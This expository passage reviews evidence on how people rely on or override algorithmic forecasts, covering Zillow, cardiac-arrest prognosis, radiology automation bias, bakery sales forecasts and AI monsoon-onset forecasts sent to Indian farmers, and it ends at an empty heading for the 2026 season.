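Zillow's public estimates of house prices, known as Zestimates, provide some of the best field evidence of a feedback loop between an algorithm's predictions and the outcomes it predicts. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) used changes to the algorithm to separate its influence on prices from other causes. They found that listings and sales responded to the Zestimate, which Zillow then quickly updated after a home was listed or sold. However, their simulations suggest that disturbances soon fade, so feedback doesn't always amplify errors.

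In medicine, the evidence that deployed AI models cause such loops is still mostly hypothetical or simulated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and Balcarcel and colleagues' cases are illustrations. The retraining cycle may also be uncommon so far, because the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that models in use often have no plan for updating.

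There is more direct evidence about doctors' forecasts. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients at one US centre who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of these patients, the outcome with full treatment was uncertain. Most of the 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

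| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this chance | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 64% | 16% |
| At least 5% | 31% | 5% |
| At least 10% | 14% | 1% |

These figures suggest that some patients might have recovered, but don't show how many. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. They did recognise patients who recovered. When 30 such cases were mixed in without their knowledge, even the most pessimistic estimate was above 25%.

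Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, come closer to observing what happens when treatment continues. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A test of eye reflexes in the first week wrongly indicated a poor outcome for 5 (17%) of the 29 tested patients who later recovered well. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that result alone, those five patients could have died, which would have made the wrong forecasts appear correct.

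No patient with two or more bad test results by day 14 had a good outcome a year later. There were only 16 such patients, so the true share who recover could still be nearly one in five. But studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no false alarms from pairs of tests. The 39 patients whom Goetze and colleagues excluded because life support was withdrawn early had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care, which makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered. The researchers acknowledge that some bias may remain, since doctors and families knew the test results and could act on them later.

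## When do people rely too much on a forecast?

When conditions change and a model's predictions get worse, the nurse, judge or shop manager who receives them may be the only person able to stop a bad decision. To do that, they have to know which predictions to follow, and most experiments suggest that people aren't very good at telling.

### Measuring reliance

With yes-or-no advice, researchers count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with help from a model that is right about 90 of them. The doctor rejects 10% of the right advice, which spoils 9 scans, and follows 70% of the wrong advice, which leaves 3 of the model's 10 errors corrected. The doctor gets 90 − 9 + 3 = 84 scans right. In general, if the model is right a share a of the time, and the person rejects a share r of the right advice and follows a share w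 of the wrong advice, the person's accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w).

This doctor would get 90 scans right instead of 84 by following the model every time, even though following all of its wrong advice sounds like severe over-reliance. High reliance on a good model is a mistake only if the person has some way to tell when the model is wrong.

Now suppose a shift cuts the model's accuracy to 60% and the doctor's habits stay the same.

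| | Correct scans when the model is right 90% of the time | Correct scans when the model is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows all advice | 90 | 60 |
| Doctor rejects 10% of right advice and follows 70% of wrong advice | 84 | 66 |

The second doctor now does better than the model without having noticed any change. So when people's performance improves relative to a model's after a shift, researchers can't conclude that those people noticed the shift.

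The rate at which people follow wrong advice can also overstate the harm, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. Knowing what they would have decided on their own is therefore useful.

When the forecast is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after people see it, and calculate

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

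If a baker expects to sell 100 loaves, sees a forecast of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is (110 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.25. A weight of zero means the baker ignored the forecast, and a weight of one means the baker adopted it. The weight is undefined when the forecast equals the baker's first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the baker's errors and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviations σ_b and σ_m, the most accurate combination puts a weight of

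σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_m²)

on the model. With a standard deviation of 20 loaves for the baker and 10 for the model, the best weight is 0.8. If a shift raises the model's to 40, the best weight falls to 0.2. A baker who keeps using 0.8 will then have errors with a standard deviation of about 32 loaves, compared with 20 for a baker who ignores the model completely. Sensible reliance has become over-reliance, although the baker hasn't changed anything.

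### Following wrong advice

Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, define *automation bias* as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and others. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

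| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because of the order of the images, the study roughly imitates a model that gets worse after people have come to trust it. But the researchers made up the suggestions, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. A real product's errors might be easier or harder to spot. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing the help that right suggestions gave.

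In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially since the experts in the mammogram experiment were not.

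Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning from the researchers. The review also mentions a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases, a problem that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average.

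People may rely too much on a forecast partly because they put in less effort when a prediction is given with high confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports this effect in an online fact-checking experiment. Overall, though, the same participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident about their own information.

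Many people worry that language models make automation bias worse, because fluent, confident writing can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

### Rejecting a model after it errs

People also avoid models after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. In one task, the forecasts predicted how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

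It is reasonable to trust a model less after seeing it fail, and this may be the right response after a distribution shift. The participants' mistake was switching to something worse. Business forecasters may also judge AI more harshly than other software. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers make larger adjustments after poor forecasts labelled as AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model.

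Automation bias and algorithm aversion may arise under different conditions. Algorithm aversion requires people to see the model's mistakes. A hurricane forecaster can compare a forecast with the storm within days, whereas a radiologist may not find out for years, if ever, that a scan showed cancer. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people get little feedback, they judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Agreement is a poor guide under distribution shift, because a doctor can come to trust a model that agrees with them about every textbook case but fails on kinds of patients that are new to both.

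### Are people and models better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on almost entirely different studies. Both use *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

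| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two scores tends to be partly lucky, as in the optimiser's curse. But if each average has an independent standard error of 0.1, this bias is at most about 0.06, too little to explain a gap of 0.35.

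In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. With yes-or-no advice, a person who follows every AI recommendation matches the AI's accuracy, so a person who does worse must have rejected more right advice than wrong advice. These losses are therefore a sign that people relied on the AI too little and judged poorly when to rely on it.

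*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways to present AI advice, found the same pattern in overrides. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who overrode at random would get the same ratio if the advice was right 68% of the time, and a worse one if it was right more often, so participants didn't necessarily choose badly which advice to override. The interfaces changed how often people followed right advice but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice.

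The 2026 figures need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than others, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

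### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

In most of these experiments, the model met cases like those in its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that this favours the model and leaves people little to add. They therefore built a distribution shift into three tasks:

- predicting whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss court, with a model trained on people aged 25 or over and tested on younger ones as well;
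- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with a model trained on people aged 26 or over;
- guessing which of five professions a person has from a short online biography, with a model trained on biographies of at least 281 characters.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided into six groups. Some groups saw the model's prediction for every case, some had only a training session with the model, and one had no help. Each person judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the model alone.

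| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model. On unfamiliar cases, the gap nearly always shrank, but no group did significantly better than the model in any task. People with help came closest in the two court tasks, where the model was barely better than chance.

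Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the model around 10 percentage points less often about young defendants, and suggest that people seemed to recognise that it was more likely to be wrong in these cases. But agreement also fell significantly in the group that never saw a prediction. Those people can't have been reacting to the model, so people's judgments of young defendants must have differed from the model's predictions. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw the predictions showed no significant drop in agreement.

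With the biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that very short biographies made people less sure of themselves, so they relied more on the model. If this is right, people may rely on a model most when a case is unfamiliar to them, and such cases are often unlike the model's training data too. In *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an interview on the website of the business school IESEG, researchers make a similar argument about rare cases. They say that people who can't explain an AI's suggestion are more likely to accept it blindly, even when it is clearly absurd.

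*Warnings and Endorsements* gives better evidence that people fail to distinguish familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. In an online experiment, participants adjusted numerical predictions from an AI model that was less reliable outside the range of its training data. If such a model is 10 too low on familiar cases and 40 too low on unfamiliar ones, someone who sees only one kind can learn to add the right amount, but someone who sees a mixture and adds 25 every time will be wrong by 15 on both. The participants' adjustments were also too similar across the two kinds of case, and those who saw a mixture were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind.

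*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results from a newer experiment for 122 questions where the AI was unsure, of which it got only 46 right. With one type of help, called Top-2, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Where people saw the AI's wrong answers directly, they adopted them more often than not. But Top-2 didn't make people less accurate than they were without help, so many of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. Even so, people who adopt the AI's answer no longer give the planner an independent opinion, which was the reason for involving them.

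### Testing the remedies

The most successful remedy in these studies is a warning about the particular case. In a second experiment, *Warnings and Endorsements* tested an alert that appeared when a case lay outside the training data. The alert brought people's predictions 35% closer to the best possible ones. An endorsement, which said that a case was familiar, brought predictions 28% closer, and using both messages brought them 49% closer. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only just outside the training range. Both messages depend on software that can recognise an unfamiliar case, which is easy when one input is out of range but much harder under concept shift, when the inputs may look normal.

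General information about a model seems to help less. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar comparisons to explain a system's stated accuracy. People understood the figure better but did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately. This makes sense, since knowing that a model is right 80% of the time doesn't help anyone identify the 20% of cases where it is wrong. After a distribution shift, the 80% figure may also be out of date.

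Showing a model's uncertainty could help people judge when to rely on a forecast in a way that general accuracy figures can't, because a model can be less certain about some cases than others. But *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who saw the full range of outcomes possible under the model moved their estimates closer to its prediction, whether the range was wide or narrow. A wide range should have made them trust the prediction less. They may have taken the extra detail as a sign of quality. After a distribution shift, the range may also be too narrow.

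Liu and colleagues also tested explanations that let some participants change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. These participants took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. They were no more accurate than people with simple explanations and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the court tasks, however, they found the model's help more useful. They were also more likely to say they had relied on age in one task and on race and sex in the other.

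People's belief that a tool has helped them is poor evidence that it has. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster.

*AutoAnalysis* seems to reach a different conclusion about explanations, since people gained more from AI in experiments that provided them. But it compared different experiments, and the ones with explanations may have had better models or easier tasks. It also measured overall improvement, which an explanation can increase by persuading people to accept more advice when most of it is right, even if they also accept more of the wrong advice.

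Another idea is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer, some had to ask for the suggestion, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A hospital that chose its software based on staff ratings might well pick one that does less to prevent over-reliance. Deciding first also slows down a nurse with 20 alerts to answer.

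Training people on a model's behaviour has a weaker record. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants in most groups practised on five or six examples chosen to show how the model worked, making their own prediction for each before seeing the true answer. The training made no significant difference to their accuracy in the court tasks. But that is very few examples, and none of the training concentrated on the unfamiliar cases where the model was weakest.

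### Overriding sales forecasts

Laboratory participants have little experience with the model and little at stake. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) instead uses records from a bakery business that introduced an AI system to forecast sales. The records cover 69 months and more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions. Staff soon began to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. When staff overrode it, their forecasts were less accurate on average.

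The forecasts also drifted downwards over time, and sales fell with them, which complicates the case for following the model. Fahse and Schmitt link the decline to the system's purpose, which was to reduce forecast error and so avoid baking too much. They conclude that the smallest error doesn't always give the best business result.

Suppose customers want 110 loaves and the system forecasts 95. A manager who follows the forecast bakes 95, sells 95 and records no error. A manager who overrides it and bakes 115 sells 110 and records an error of 5. If each sale earns 6 and each leftover loaf loses 4, as at the cake shop in an earlier section, the first manager makes 570 and the second makes 640. The override makes more money despite its larger recorded error. If the system then learns from recorded sales, its forecasts may keep falling, as the loaf orders did in the previous section. This may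 not explain the bakery's decline in sales, but anyone who judges overrides by forecast error should check how often the shelves were empty.

Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, used interviews and almost a million decisions from a bakery chain in Central Europe to study why bakers overrule a forecast. The bakers did so on purpose, partly because they had information the system lacked, including what they could see and feel. They also cared about things other than efficiency that they considered part of their craft. Overrides made for this second reason are decisions rather than predictions, so they should not be scored as forecasts.

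Studies of other companies disagree about when overrides improve accuracy. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which people improved forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low, and least when they were short-range and uncertainty was high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, says that managers' overrides helped when past data were scarce or uncertainty was high. "Uncertainty" may mean different things in the two sources. Demand can be uncertain because it is random, in which case a manager can't predict it either, or because of a recent change that the manager may know about before it shows up in the data, such as a new road beside the shop.

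New products are a good test because a model has no past sales of them to learn from. *Predictably Unpredictable?* compares forecasts for Canyon Bicycles. A machine-learning model that used data on similar earlier products had 24% less error than experts' forecasts. Adding the experts' forecasts to the model cut the error by a further 14%, or about 35% in total, so the experts had information that the model lacked. The company could use this information without letting the experts overrule the model, since the combined forecast weights their opinion by its past accuracy. That weight could be wrong after a shift, however.

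Managers may also override a model for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, describes managers who had to agree on stock with independent store owners. The owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. The managers tended to give them what they wanted, and the forecasts got worse.

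### Lost skills and abandoned backups

The experiments so far measure individual decisions. An organisation can also become too dependent on a model over several years, as its staff lose the skill to work without the model or the organisation gives up its older methods. There is much less evidence about this. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

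One of the few measurements of possible overreliance comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during the examination. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to getting help. But this was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the skill would return after a few weeks without AI.

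The fear that people will lose their backup methods rests mostly on reasoning, though the reasoning is sensible. Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 a year to keep staff practised in a manual method, which would save $1 million in any year when the model failed badly. The backup is worth its cost if such failures happen more than once in 20 years on average. In years without a failure, the spending looks wasteful, and a new manager may well cut it. If the true rate is one year in ten, the backup is worth twice what it costs, but there is still a 59% chance of five years in a row without a failure.

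## How can a forecast help people who must decide for themselves?

A hospital or a shop can give its staff rules for using a forecast, but nobody can do that for millions of small farmers, who have different land, savings and crops. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million of them and left each farmer to decide what to do.

### When to plant

Many Indian farmers depend on rain from a single season of about four months. If a farmer plants after a few wet days and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) warn that a farmer misled by such a *false onset* can lose the whole crop. But a farmer who waits to be sure the rains have begun loses part of the growing season.

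The monsoon's timing also affects what to plant. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate from district records that a monsoon three weeks late reduces rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even if total rainfall is the same. A farmer who expects a late monsoon might therefore plant less cotton, or less of everything, and look for other work.

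The India Meteorological Department has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, but that date is only weakly related to when the rains start elsewhere. The department's forecasts of the monsoon's progress further north extend only one to three days ahead, which is too late to change most plans.

The 2025 programme instead forecast the local start of continuous rain. Its definition of *onset* requires a five-day wet spell with at least the typical amount of rain for the area, and no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. It also excludes rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally didn't count rain in April or May as the monsoon.

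### Probabilities instead of an instruction

Suppose it has just rained, and p is the chance that this is a false onset. Compared with waiting, planting now gains G if the rain continues and loses L if it stops. Planting is better on average if

(1 − p)G > pL, which means p < G/(G + L).

Here are two invented farmers who both receive a forecast of a 30% chance of a false onset.

| Farmer | Gain if the rain continues | Loss if it stops | Should plant if the chance of a false onset is below | Average result of planting at 30% |
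|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has some irrigation and another income | 4 | 6 | 40% | +1 |
| Would have to borrow to buy more seed | 4 | 16 | 20% | −2 |

The first farmer should plant and the second should wait, so if the ministry gives everyone the same instruction, it harms one of them. It can't send each farmer the right instruction because it doesn't know their circumstances.

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) prove that no farmer does worse on average by receiving calibrated probabilities than by receiving a yes-or-no message based on them. This is because a farmer who has the probabilities can still do whatever the simpler message would have led them to do.

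This argument holds only if the forecasts are calibrated. If the true chance of a false onset is 30% and the message gives 10%, the second farmer will plant and lose 2 on average. Farmers must also understand the numbers. PxD, a non-profit that runs advice services for farmers, tested different wordings before the ministry sent the messages. According to PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026), farmers preferred words such as "high chance" alongside the numbers, and understood "20%" better when it was explained as "20 in 100". They also preferred short messages with familiar phrases such as "continuous rainy season".

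A forecast given only in words would lose some information, since one person may take "high chance" to mean 60% and another 90%. In the report, a farmer, Arvindkumar Haridas, recalls a message that continuous rain would come before 24 June "with high chances". He may have forgotten the number or never needed it, but a neighbour with more to lose might have needed it.

### What the farmer already knows

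A calibrated forecast can still make people worse off if they use it in place of better information. Weather researchers often judge a forecast of the onset of the rains against *climatology*, a prediction based only on when the rains began in past years. Late in a dry June, climatology may imply that the rains have probably already begun, although farmers can see that they haven't.

Aitken and colleagues therefore built a baseline that takes account of the lack of rain so far. It starts with onset dates from 124 years of rain-gauge records, smoothed into a probability distribution, and updates them each week with

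P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week)/P(onset after today).

For an area around 18 degrees north, climatology gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If onset hasn't happened by 26 June, that chance rises to 42%. Onset therefore comes after 26 June in only about a fifth of years (0.09/0.42 ≈ 0.21). Once a farmer knows that this is one of those years, the chance for each remaining week is nearly five times as high.

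Now suppose an AI model gives a 25% chance for that week. A farmer who had expected 42% and took the model's figure at face value might stop preparing the field just when the rain was becoming likely, even though the forecast would seem informative when compared with the 9%. Any new information helps farmers who combine a forecast sensibly with what they already know. Aitken and colleagues show that a forecast is safe on average for farmers who simply adopt it if it is calibrated and already includes the information they assume it includes.

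No forecaster can include everything every farmer knows, so the new baseline is only an approximation. Burlig and colleagues found that some farmers in their study expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others did, and that nearly half of the variation was between farmers in the same village. Many farmers probably have less information than a model with 124 years of records contains, but some may know useful things about their own fields that the model doesn't include.

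How well the AI models perform depends on the baseline they are compared with. Masiwal and colleagues compared six of them and a leading physics-based model with ordinary climatology. Nearly all did better up to about 15 days ahead, with errors typically around two days smaller in the main monsoon region. But Aitken and colleagues compared the AI models with the updated baseline and concluded that their forecasts more than a week ahead weren't good enough to send out on their own.

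### Correcting an overconfident model

One of the two AI models they chose was Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network and produces a range of forecasts. Onset happened less often than its raw probabilities implied, so Aitken and colleagues corrected them with a simple statistical adjustment. At longer lead times, the corrected model still did worse than the updated baseline on some measures.

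They then combined NeuralGCM, ECMWF's AI model AIFS and the updated baseline in a *multinomial logistic regression*, a formula that turns several inputs into probabilities for several outcomes. Here the outcomes are onset in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. The main inputs are the baseline's probability for each week and the wettest five days and driest ten days in each AI model's forecast.

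The regression learns from past seasons how often onset followed each combination of inputs. If both AI models predict heavy rain next week, but onset followed such predictions only half the time in the past, the regression will give a probability near 50%, even if the raw models put it much higher. It can also weight the AI models heavily for next week and shift weight to the historical record by the fourth week.

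This also avoids a problem with the definition of onset. To confirm an onset 15 days from now, a forecaster needs to know that no long dry spell will occur in the 30 days after it, which requires a 45-day rainfall forecast. The AI models can't predict rain that far ahead. The blend instead gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when such spells have usually been the real start of the monsoon.

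The historical records could become misleading if climate change moves the monsoon. But Aitken and colleagues found that training the baseline on fewer years made the baseline worse while barely reducing the accuracy of the blend, so forecasters could probably drop the oldest records without losing much accuracy.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table shows how much better the blend did than ordinary climatology over all forecasts up to four weeks ahead. The *ranked probability score* is like the Brier score but penalises a forecast less for being wrong by one week than by three.

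| Period | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in ranked probability score | Increase in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | 5–10% | 20–25% | 3–5 points |
| 2025 | about 20% | about 20% | 20 points |

For each year from 2000 to 2024, the researchers made forecasts with a formula fitted to the other years. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than the updated baseline's. This advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for all four weeks.

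These results may slightly overstate how well the formula works. The AI models had trained on many of the same years, and the researchers chose the formula that did best on those years. The formula also has nearly 150 coefficients, which is a lot to fit to 25 monsoon seasons, even with data from 32 areas. When the researchers tested it on 1965 to 1978, its gains over the updated baseline were smaller and lasted only three weeks. But weather data from before satellites were poorer, so the weaker results don't necessarily mean that the formula was overfitted.

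The 2025 monsoon was unusual. It reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. People who judged by its arrival in the south would have expected early rain everywhere. From 20 May, both AI models predicted the early burst and the long dry period after it.

According to Aitken and colleagues, the blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year, but climatology did much worse, so the blend's improvement over it was larger. For example, if the blend's Brier score is 0.54, that is a 7% improvement when climatology scores 0.58 and a 20% improvement when climatology scores 0.675. Staying as accurate under changed conditions is still a good result, because a forecast is most valuable when past experience is a poor guide. But this evidence comes from one season, in which the whole region experienced the same pause.

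The 2025 scores also leave out forecasts that arrived too late. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, onset by the agricultural definition came before the first message went out. Five more areas received a forecast one to three days after onset, because the ministry kept sending messages until the Meteorological Department declared the monsoon's arrival, which it does by different criteria. Leaving these forecasts out is fair when testing the model, but farmers in a quarter of the areas had no warning before their rain started.

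### Why a good harvest proves little

Aitken and colleagues argue that the programme can't be judged by whether farmers who got the forecast had better harvests in a single season. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions, and the flood doesn't come. The precautions could have been sensible, but a trial that year would show that the forecast cost the farmers money. Even a trial with a million farmers would have this problem, because all of them had the same weather.

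Even the average income over many years can mislead farmers who want to avoid disaster. In one example, the chance of drought is 10%. Without insurance, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The farmer values an income at its square root, so losing a given amount hurts more when income is low.

Without a forecast, the farmer is better off not insuring. If a forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the other 20%, the farmer insures only in the risky years.

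| | Average income | Average value to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast, never insures | 90 | 9.0 |
| Forecast, insures in risky years | 89.7 | 9.3 |

The forecast has reduced the farmer's average income but made the farmer better off, so researchers who measured only income would conclude that it did harm.

Aitken and colleagues recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions in response to a forecast. If the forecast is calibrated and includes what farmers already know, and they understand it, they will change a decision only when they expect to gain from it. Without these conditions, a changed decision may not be an improvement. The radiologists described in an earlier section also changed their decisions when they followed wrong suggestions. After a distribution shift, a badly calibrated forecast could change millions of decisions for the worse and still pass this test,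 so forecasters have to check calibration separately.

### A trial in 250 villages

The best evidence that farmers act on such forecasts comes from Burlig and colleagues' randomised trial in Telangana, in southern India. The trial used a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute, rather than the AI blend, to predict the local onset about 40 days ahead. The researchers told farmers that this method had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten.

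Researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast of the monsoon's onset, 100 to a control group and 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon. Beforehand, they asked farmers when they expected the monsoon to arrive. That year's forecast was for an average onset, so it was bad news for farmers who expected an early monsoon and good news for those who expected a late one.

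Farmers in the forecast villages ended up with expectations 26% closer to the monsoon's actual date than those in the control villages. The third of farmers who had expected the latest monsoon increased their investment in farming by 0.31 standard deviations. According to the Innovation Commission (2025), their spending before the harvest rose by 34%. Those who had expected an early monsoon seemed to invest slightly less, though this could be due to chance, and those in the middle barely changed their investment. Average investment alone would have made the forecast seem less useful, because the opposite reactions partly cancelled out.

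The effect on farmers' welfare is less certain. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, but both results only just reached statistical significance. Farmers who invested more also harvested more but didn't earn significantly higher profits. Floods hit many of the villages that July, and when the researchers left out the affected farmers, the results were closer to what they had expected.

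The forecast turned out to be right, so the trial can't show what happens when farmers trust a wrong one. The method would have misled them in 13 of the 50 years in its record. In those years, farmers who had planted more land because of the forecast could have lost more than those who had never heard it.

### Did farmers use the 2025 forecasts?

The Indian government's Press Information Bureau reports that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the 2025 forecasts. Government call centres collected the figures through telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*.

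These surveys had no comparison group. A farmer who delayed sowing because the ground was dry might credit the message even if they would have waited without it. People may also want to give a government caller a helpful answer, and those who ignored the messages may be less likely to answer the phone. The true share could be much lower, and the figures don't show whether the changes helped.

A randomised comparison in the state of Odisha should be more informative. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that farmers in 57 blocks (the administrative areas below a district) received voice calls as well as text messages, while farmers in 61 other blocks received only texts. Researchers then surveyed about 1,000 farmers in each group. PxD lists the study as completed but has not posted its results. Because both groups were sent the forecast, the study can measure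 only what the calls added. If it finds no difference, the forecasts may still have helped both groups.

Michael Kremer, an economist who helps lead the programme, estimates that it likely generates more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spends, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. Text messages are so cheap that even a small benefit per farmer could give a high return. But Kremer's figure is a projection, and nobody has yet measured the benefit of the 2025 forecasts.

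### The 2026 season

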